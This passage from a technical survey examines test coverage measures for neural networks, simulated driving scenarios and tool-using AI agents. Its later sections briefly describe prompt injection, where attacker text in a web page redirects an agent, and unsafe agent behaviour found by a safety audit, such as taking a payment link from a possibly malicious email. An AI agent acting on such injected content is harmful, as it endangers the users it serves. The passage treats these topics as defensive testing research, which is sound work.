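A neuron is a small unit of a network that combines the numbers it receives and outputs one number. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is active if its output exceeds a threshold $t$, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

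Here $T$ is the set of tests and $N$ is the set of neurons. (The paper's formula requires every test to activate the neuron, but the text makes clear that one test is enough.) With $t = 0.75$, the ten inputs that ran all the code activated between 0.3% and 33% of the neurons.

The idea behind neuron coverage is that each neuron responds to some feature of the input, so a neuron that stays inactive during testing means an untested feature. There is some support for this from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 of about 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46.

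Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold, though. In a small example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input covers 67% of the neurons at $t = 0$ and 17% at $t = 0.75$. Full coverage can also be easy to reach. Sekhon and Fleming (*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, 2019) reached 100% on a small digit-reading network with two images, and could still find many more images that exposed errors.

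### Full coverage and a broken rule

A controller with two neurons shows how this can happen. One neuron outputs $a = \max(0, x)$, so it is active for positive $x$. The other outputs $b = \max(0, -x)$, so it is active for negative $x$. The controller returns $a + b$, which is the absolute value of $x$. The rule is that the output must not exceed 10.

| Test | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
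| $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | met |
| $x = -1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | met |
| $x = 15$ | 15 | 0 | 15 | broken |

With a threshold of 0, the first two tests reach 100% neuron coverage and both pass. The third breaks the rule but adds no coverage, because the neuron it activates already counts as covered. Whether the rule holds depends on how large the output is, but neuron coverage records only whether each neuron's activation exceeded the threshold.

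Later criteria keep more of the detail. Most of them use the training data to find each neuron's normal range. If the training inputs ran from −8 to 8, each neuron's range is 0 to 8, and a tester could still satisfy these criteria without finding the fault:

| Criterion | What it counts | Passing tests that reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| K-multisection coverage | sections of each neuron's normal range that contain an output | ±0.5, ±1.5, … ±7.5, with eight sections |
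| Strong activation coverage | neurons that go above their normal range | 9 and −9 |
| Top-k coverage | neurons that are ever among the $k$ most active in their layer | 1 and −1, with $k = 1$ |
| Surprise coverage | bands of distance from the training data that contain a test | 8.5 and 9.5, with bands of 0–1 and 1–2 |

Surprise adequacy, which the last row uses, measures how far the neurons' outputs for a new input are from their outputs for the training data. It comes closest to finding the fault, because $x = 15$ is 7 away from the nearest training input. But the tester must choose where the bands end, and if they end at 2, no test needs to go beyond $x = 10$.

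Neuron boundary coverage also counts outputs below the normal range. Neither neuron here can produce such an output, because neither can go below zero, so no set of tests can reach 100% coverage.

Other criteria measure combinations of neurons across layers. Sun and colleagues ask for pairs of tests between which only one neuron in a layer switches on or off and a chosen neuron in the next layer switches too. Sekhon and Fleming count on/off combinations of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. On three digit-reading networks, 550 generated tests reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% of these combinations. Some of the missing combinations may be impossible, just as $a$ and $b$ can never both be active.

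### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

By 2019 researchers had proposed enough of these criteria that others began to check whether they worked. The early studies used image networks that are small by today's standards, and their results mostly counted against coverage.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks and retrained each in three ways, for 100 in total. They compared coverage with robustness, which they measured partly with a score that estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1.

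This is weaker evidence against coverage than it sounds. Every network on a given dataset got the same test images, so the correlation compares networks, whereas a tester wants to compare test suites. The retraining results are more relevant. Dong and colleagues retrained networks with adversarial examples (images altered slightly to make a network err) added to the training data. The networks whose test coverage rose most from such images did not become more robust than the others. But as Dong and colleagues point out, retraining isn't like fixing a bug, because the retrained network may differ from the original in many other ways.

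Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the test suites by altering images to fool eight networks and adding a term to the search that rewarded activity spread over more neurons. Different settings gave 2,095 suites, with more than 200,000 images in total. Of 64 correlations between coverage and success at fooling the network, two were strong and positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural images, as 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative.

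Part of this may be a trade-off, since a search that must also activate idle neurons has fewer ways to fool the network. The study is therefore good evidence against maximising neuron coverage, but it doesn't show that a test suite with high coverage is bad. Harel-Canada and colleagues make a similar point and don't call coverage useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that earlier papers reported such good results because their tools also searched for adversarial examples, and that this search probably found the faults.

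Adversarial examples are an odd standard because a car mostly encounters ordinary scenes. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used unaltered images. They also grouped misclassified images with similar features and counted each group as one fault, to avoid counting the same fault many times. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group at a time. Accuracy on the rest of that group rose from zero to an average of 67% and 69%, compared with 28% and 30% on other groups, so the groups seem to be largely separate faults.

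They then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared the number of faults in each set with its coverage and with the diversity of its images. Their best measure of diversity was

$$G(S) = \det(VV^{\top}),$$

where each row of $V$ lists the features of one image, as extracted by a separate network. The determinant is the squared volume that the rows span. For two rows of length 1, it is 1 if they are at right angles and 0.03 if they are only 10° apart, so near-duplicates add very little.

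For four of the networks, the correlation between this diversity and the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every size. The correlation for neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29 and was statistically significant in two of 20 cases, when chance would produce about one. Diversity clearly did better, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the rankings. Diversity's more practical advantage is that measuring it requires no access to the network under test, which a tester often doesn't have.

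### The dispute over layer-wise coverage

One response was to design a better criterion. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that the basic mistake was to treat neurons like separate lines of code, when the neurons in a layer work together. They set eight requirements. A criterion should:

1. use the neurons' actual outputs instead of on/off states;
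2. take account of correlations between neurons;
3. describe how a layer's outputs are distributed;
4. distinguish common outputs from rare ones;
5. be able to use information from the training data;
6. run as matrix operations, which graphics chips do quickly;
7. be cheap to update when a new test arrives;
8. need no settings chosen by the tester.

Their own criterion, NLC, meets all eight. It takes the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how far their outputs vary together, averages the absolute values, and adds up the layers:

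$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|,$$

where $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. The pairs include each neuron with itself, which gives its variance. On nine networks for images and text, Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC tracked the diversity of a test suite and its ability to reveal errors. When it guided a search, the search found more varied errors and more natural inputs.

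*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, January 2026) argues that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because adding a test should never lower coverage but can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the result is 62.5, while the reverse order gives 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure this effect. The lowest value was 1% to 4% below the highest on a dataset of small images and 7% to 10% below on a larger one. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total.

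Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC. Yuan and colleagues assumed that certain test suites were better than others and checked whether NLC ranked them that way. They assumed, for example, that ordinary test images are better than adversarially altered ones that leave the network's answer unchanged. When Kim and colleagues tried both kinds on 101 mutants, the ordinary images detected 44 and the altered ones 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are worse.

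The critics are right about when to stop testing. NLC has no maximum, so no value of it shows that a network has been tested enough. However, Kim and colleagues do not criticise the study in which NLC guided a search, and the two-neuron controller shows why NLC could work there. Tests at $x = s$ and $x = -s$ give an NLC of $s^2/4$, which is 0.25 at ±1 and 56.25 at ±15. A search for higher NLC would therefore try inputs further from zero and soon find one where the controller breaks the rule.

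### Coverage as a guide

Used this way, coverage only has to help find inputs worth trying, and a bad choice wastes one run. DeepXplore, which was built for this, starts from an image for which several networks give the same output and alters it until one network's output differs, while also trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. In one case, a network steered left on a road image but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

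DeepXplore offers only thin evidence that the coverage goal helps. In three experiments with handwritten digits, the goal raised "diversity" by 19% on average and reduced the number of disagreements found between networks by 12%. Diversity here is the distance between each altered image and its original. The only alteration allowed was to make the image lighter or darker, so a higher figure means a bigger change in brightness rather than a wider range of faults. For policies that act over many steps, the replication of MDPFuzz found that coverage guidance usually didn't help.

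Test adequacy metrics are probably better suited to choosing which data to label than to showing that a network has been tested enough. A carmaker can easily run millions of recorded frames through its network, but people have to label them. Surprise adequacy or image diversity can pick out frames unlike those already labelled, and a poor choice only wastes some labelling time. The carmaker still needs a random sample to estimate how often the network fails.

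### Neuron coverage in language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested neuron coverage criteria on language models such as BERT, GPT-2, T5 and Llama. Any new input tends to raise coverage, so they compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain random noise, a control that many earlier studies lacked. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, which suggests that the criteria respond mainly to novelty.

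Coverage criteria did better at measuring the variety of inputs. Coverage changed as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the input distribution became more diverse, and in 30 of 33 when the range of categories became more diverse. Using coverage to guide test generation raised the number of adversarial inputs by about 3% to 5% (the paper gives two figures), and Ren and colleagues doubt that this is worth the computation. The models tested are far smaller than those that run today's agents. An airline that rents a model through another company's interface also can't see the model's neurons.

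Newer proposals for language models don't give every neuron equal weight. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, look only at patterns of internal activity linked to chosen safety concepts, and use them to rank sets of harmful requests. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) gives up on neurons and counts the requirements in a prompt. It measures how surprising a model finds a test $T$, then measures again with extra emphasis on one requirement $R_i$. The test covers that requirement if

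$$H(T \mid R_i \text{ emphasised}) - H(T \mid \text{all requirements}) < \tau,$$

where $H$ is the average surprise per token (a word or part of one) and $\tau$ is a threshold. If emphasising the insurance rule makes a test about an insured customer less surprising, the test probably has something to do with that rule. An airline manager could act on a list of uncovered rules much more easily than on a list of inactive neurons. But a test can be relevant to a rule and still expect the wrong answer, so the manager would have to check the expected result as well.

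## What can coverage measure for driving scenarios and agent behaviour?

A tester can list situations and count how many of them the tests include, which needs no access to the policy or its neurons. The car's list might contain cut-ins, rain and motorcycles, and the airline agent's might contain the grounds for cancelling. A tester who finds no test with rain can easily write one.

### Testing pairs of conditions

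Suppose a driving scenario has ten parameters, such as the weather, the time of day and the type of vehicle ahead, and the tester picks five values for each. That gives $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. At a minute per simulation, one machine would need more than 18 years to run them all.

Pairwise testing requires far fewer runs. Each pair of values from two different parameters has to occur together in at least one run. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. A run covers one combination from each pair, or 45 in total, so the suite needs at least 25 runs. A few dozen well-chosen runs are enough to cover all 1,125.

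Such a suite will include rain at night but may not include a motorcycle ahead in those conditions. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and each run covers 120 of them. A suite of 40 runs therefore covers at most 4,800, or 32%, and misses at least two thirds of the faults that need three particular conditions at once. Covering all 15,000 takes at least 125 runs.

The airline's cancellation rules show how much this can matter. They depend on five yes-or-no facts, and these six tests cover every pair of answers:

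| Booked within 24 hours | Airline cancelled the flight | Business class | Insured | Reason is one that insurance covers | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | cancel |
| no | yes | no | no | yes | cancel |
| no | yes | no | yes | no | cancel |
| no | no | yes | no | no | cancel |
| yes | no | no | no | yes | cancel |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no | cancel |

An agent that cancels everything passes all six tests. This can happen because a refusal is right only if the first three answers are all "no", and pairwise testing doesn't have to include that combination. There are only 32 combinations, so the tester should run them all.

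Covering a combination of parameter values also doesn't guarantee that the run really tests it. For example, a run with rain and a cut-in reveals little if a third parameter puts all the cars in a traffic jam.

### Rare and common situations

Coverage can count the items on a list or weight them by how often they occur in use. If $L$ is the list, $T$ the tested items and $q_i$ the share of driving that item $i$ makes up, the two measures are

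$$C_{\text{list}} = \frac{|T|}{|L|}, \qquad C_{\text{use}} = \sum_{i \in T} q_i.$$

Suppose a carmaker lists 20 situations, and four everyday ones, such as following another car, make up 95% of driving. Testing only those four gives 20% coverage by a plain count of situations and 95% when each is weighted by its share of driving, while testing only the other 16 gives 80% and 5%. The weighted figure suits estimating how often the car will fail, and the plain count suits looking for faults. Neither measure accounts for harm, so a failure that scrapes a bumper counts the same as one that kills a pedestrian unless the tester adds a weight for severity.

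*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed list of 95 types of conflict, such as a rear-end near miss or a turn across another car's path, taken from a large study of human drivers. People label some ten-second driving scenes with these types, a vision-language model learns to label more, and a small model then learns to predict the labels from the car's own processed sensor data. Labelling then takes little effort, but if the car's software fails to detect a cyclist, the small model may well miss the conflict too. Because the list is based on human drivers, it also has no entry for a remote worker who gives the car a wrong answer, as happened with the Waymo car in Austin.

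### Traffic patterns as graphs

In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (February 2026), Mühlenstädt and Bause say that coverage arguments usually treat each factor alone or combine two or three. Their method represents all the road users in a scene together as a graph. Each road user is a node, and the edges record who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. A program searches each graph for 18 patterns that the researchers defined by hand.

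They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA:

| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lane and exposes whatever is in front of it. The 0.3% amounts to about six scenes, so a plain count would mark the pattern as covered, and only the comparison with real traffic shows how little the suite tests it. There are good reasons for a test suite to contain a higher proportion of dangerous scenes than ordinary driving, so the comparison is best used to find patterns that are nearly absent from the suite.

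The 18 patterns matched only 62% of the road users overall, so Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. A tester can then look for recorded scenes with no close simulated match, without naming a pattern first. The result still depends on what the graphs contain. Theirs include speeds, distances and types of road user but not weather, so the same traffic on a dry road and on ice gives the same graph.

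### Which simulated runs count?

Some newer simulators are learned world models, which use a neural network to generate the other traffic or the camera images in response to what the car under test does. They may omit part of the requested scenario or produce a crash that could not happen on a real road.

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) separates three kinds of coverage. Requested coverage counts the situations the tester asked for. Realised coverage counts those that occurred in the simulation. Valid coverage leaves out duplicates and runs spoiled by simulator errors. If the tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets cars in daylight, the run adds nothing to realised coverage of rainy nights.

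Cui and colleagues sent 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator with learned camera images, using two driving networks. DriveArena completed 304 runs and only part of the other 56. Longer runs failed more often. With the driving network UniAD, 84 of 90 five-second runs were complete, compared with 58 of 90 that were meant to last 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15 requests, UniAD never responded, so those runs provide no evidence about its driving. Some of the 304 complete runs may still have the wrong weather, because Cui and colleagues didn't separately evaluate how well the images matched the requests.

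The danger of ignoring validity is clearest in another experiment, with 1,219 events from the traffic simulator TeraSim. Cui and colleagues classed 690 of them as artefacts, such as apparent failures caused by errors in the simulation. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events:

| Selection method | Valid failures | Artefacts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | 17 | 58 | 24% |
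| Highest risk | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 23% |

Selecting events for coverage alone filled more than half the suite with artefacts, because strange events cover unusual items on the list. WM-Cov's result is weaker than it looks because its selection score penalises events already labelled as artefacts, and the same labels are then used to count the artefacts it selected. In an audit of 141 events, the labels identified artefacts perfectly, but overall agreement was only 41%, with a kappa of 0.28, mainly because of disputes over which failures were duplicates. Testers could therefore count quite different numbers of distinct failures in the same runs.

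WM-Cov also includes a stopping rule, which allows testing to end once recent runs add little valid coverage and no new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and no required item is missing. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop testing in one simulator. However, if the simulator never generates a school bus with its stop arms out, the results will still stabilise without one.

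### How companies decide when to stop

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners, at nine companies in six countries, about how they test automated driving. None described an established way to tell whether a set of scenarios was complete or realistic enough.

The companies combine written requirements, performance figures and engineering experience. Two described waiting until the car's behaviour stays consistent as mileage grows, and one of them releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. Two practitioners said time and resources also influence how much they test.

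Seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers, so the sample may not represent the industry. But if a standard method existed, at least one of nine companies would probably have mentioned it. The UN rules of June 2026 let the manufacturer choose the coverage metric and target. The manufacturer will have to defend that choice, and these practitioners had no agreed basis for making it.

### Five coverage measures for an agent

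AgentAssay, whose statistical verdicts an earlier section covered, also measures how thoroughly tests exercise an agent. Bhardwaj defines five measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tool coverage | tools called at least once, divided by all available tools |
| Path coverage | distinct sequences of actions and tool calls, divided by an estimate of how many exist |
| State coverage | $1 - e^{-n/\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of distinct simplified states seen and $\lambda$ the number expected |
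| Boundary coverage | smallest and largest argument values tried, divided by all such values |
| Model coverage | language models tested, divided by those the agent is meant to support |

The overall score is the geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes the total zero.

Full tool coverage is easy to reach. A few conversations that call each of the airline agent's twelve tools once are enough, even if the only cancellation is a permitted one. Bhardwaj notes that a single trivial call counts as much as varied use. A worse problem for the airline is that a correct refusal doesn't call `cancel_reservation`, so a suite containing only forbidden cancellation requests covers that tool only if the agent wrongly cancels.

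Boundary coverage is meant to add varied inputs, but it covers only the arguments of tool calls. The call to cancel contains a reservation number but not the booking time, so a booking made exactly 24 hours ago doesn't count as a boundary.

Path coverage needs an estimate of the paths nobody has seen. Bhardwaj borrows one from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species live in an area. If the tests produce $d$ distinct paths, of which $f_1$ occur once and $f_2$ occur twice, the estimated total is

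$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

If testing has found 40 paths, 20 seen once and 10 seen twice, the estimated total is 60 paths and the coverage is 67%. If the next run follows a new path, coverage falls to 65%, because another path seen only once suggests that more are still unseen. When the test requests are a random sample of real ones, a related estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good is often more useful. It estimates the chance that the next conversation follows a new path as $f_1$, the number of paths seen once, divided by the number of runs. After 200 runs in this example, that chance is about 10%, so the known paths make up about two thirds of all paths but about 90% of conversations.

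In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) create tests from tool sequences. Their program samples thousands of plausible sequences, picks a varied subset and has a language model write a customer request for each. This more than doubled the number of distinct tool combinations in τ²-bench. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 82–94% to 28–61%, but they also made the simulated customers vaguer and added misleading records, so the drop isn't due to coverage alone. Different rules can also produce the same tool sequence. Refusing an uninsured customer and refusing an insured one whose plans have changed can take the same lookups, and the method keeps each sequence only once, so it may test only one of these refusals.

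### Counting written instructions

A list of written rules distinguishes those two refusals. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, June 2026) applies this idea to skills, which are reusable instruction documents for agents, such as a guide to editing spreadsheets. A language model rewrote each instruction in the form "When …, the agent shall …", and people corrected the results. An instruction counts as covered if its "when" part occurs during a run, whether or not the agent then obeys. Coverage is therefore separate from correctness, as it is for lines of code.

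The 202 skill documents in the benchmark SkillsBench contained 4,283 such instructions. Five agents worked through the benchmark's 87 tasks three times each and covered between 38.7% and 45.5% of the instructions on average. Coverage was limited mostly because the tasks didn't require the other instructions. For example, an agent that only has to extract text from a PDF doesn't need the instructions on merging files.

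Tan and colleagues used a language model for the labelling and checked it on 359 instruction-run pairs. Two people agreed on whether the instruction was covered in 98% of the pairs, and the model agreed with them in 89%. That is good agreement, but the model's 11% disagreement rate is larger than the seven-point gap between the agents, so their order means little. If all the model's errors went the same way, the true figure for the agent in the sample could be anywhere from 32% to 55%, rather than the reported 43.6%.

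The labels also help with repairs. Tan and colleagues took failed tasks in which the agent had disobeyed a relevant instruction, made that instruction more prominent and ran the tasks again. On average, 16% of each agent's failed tasks then succeeded. Some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without the change, since one failed run was enough to select them.

### Unsafe behaviour outside the benchmark

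An audit from March 2026 looks for what existing lists leave out. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, examined three safety benchmarks for agents that use tools. For each benchmark, their method, SafeAudit, works as follows:

1. A language model writes a rule for each test case that would prevent the unsafe behaviour in it. The researchers reduce these to a short list.
2. Another prompt generates new cases by going through possible chains of tool calls and imagining how each could go wrong.
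3. The agent attempts the new cases while the rules are added to its instructions one at a time. A case that becomes safe drops out.
4. Cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered.

In one new case, the agent replies to the right email about an invoice but takes the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email.

The main result is that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. That is a percentage of the cases SafeAudit generated, so it doesn't estimate how much of all unsafe behaviour the benchmarks miss. The rate also depends heavily on the agent. For the same health benchmark, it was 69.6% with GPT-4o mini and 13.4% with GPT-5. GPT-5's rate was lower because it applied its rules better to new situations, not because the benchmark was more complete. Across the five settings in which Chen and colleagues tried GPT-5, the rate ranged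 from 6.6% to 13.4%.

The procedure may also undercount unsafe cases, because it drops a case the first time the agent handles it safely. An agent that behaved unsafely 90% of the time, regardless of the rules, would have a 65% chance of handling any given case safely at least once in ten attempts. The audit still shows that unsafe cases exist beyond these benchmarks, so a perfect benchmark score doesn't make an agent safe.

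### What agent developers test

Most developers of open-source agents write tests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* looked at 157 projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% and tests related to security or safety in 60.5%. Only eight projects, or 5.1%, had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks, in which an attacker puts text in a web page or file to redirect the agent. The study records only whether a project has each kind of test, so one security test counts the same as a thousand.

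In October 2026, Xiong, Ge and colleagues measured how much of the code in ten popular agents such tests reach (*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*). They focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as a branch that reads a reply and decides which tool to run. On average, the tests exercised 41% of these branches. Developers best tested the handling of tool calls, where the allowed inputs are explicit, and tested the coordination of longer tasks worst.

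The researchers also planted faults in this code. The tests caught 34% of them on average. Another 38% were in code that no test ran, and 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing. So the tests caught only a little more than half of the faults they reached. The same can happen with any list in this section. For example, an airline suite might exercise every rule in the rulebook but check only the final database.

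### Does coverage predict later failures?

Across the ten agents, branch coverage and the share of planted faults caught have a correlation of about 0.95, which is some evidence that coverage matters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a test can't catch a fault in code it never runs. Part of it may also arise because developers who write more tests write better ones.

Real bugs are a stronger test. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes new tests for uncovered branches. Its tests detected only 43 of 250 bugs from the projects' histories, but the best competing tool detected 2. In the latest versions, Xiong's tool found 122 bugs, of which developers have confirmed 69. Higher coverage may not fully explain its advantage, because the tool also sets up more realistic model replies than its competitors. All these bugs are in the ordinary code around the model, where coverage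 has always worked best, so the result is little evidence of whether the model will cancel a booking it shouldn't.

The evidence for the other measures is more indirect. It shows that a method covers more situations, finds gaps in a benchmark or selects fewer artefacts, but not that policies whose tests have higher coverage fail less often in service. To show that, researchers would have to record coverage before each release, count the failures afterwards, and compare test suites of the same size, because larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults whatever the measure counts.

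A company can start by checking whether the situation in each of its past incidents was on its list beforehand. If it wasn't, the list needs improving. If it was on the list but no test exercised it, higher coverage might have helped. If a test exercised it and passed, higher coverage would not have helped, and the company needs a better oracle or more runs.
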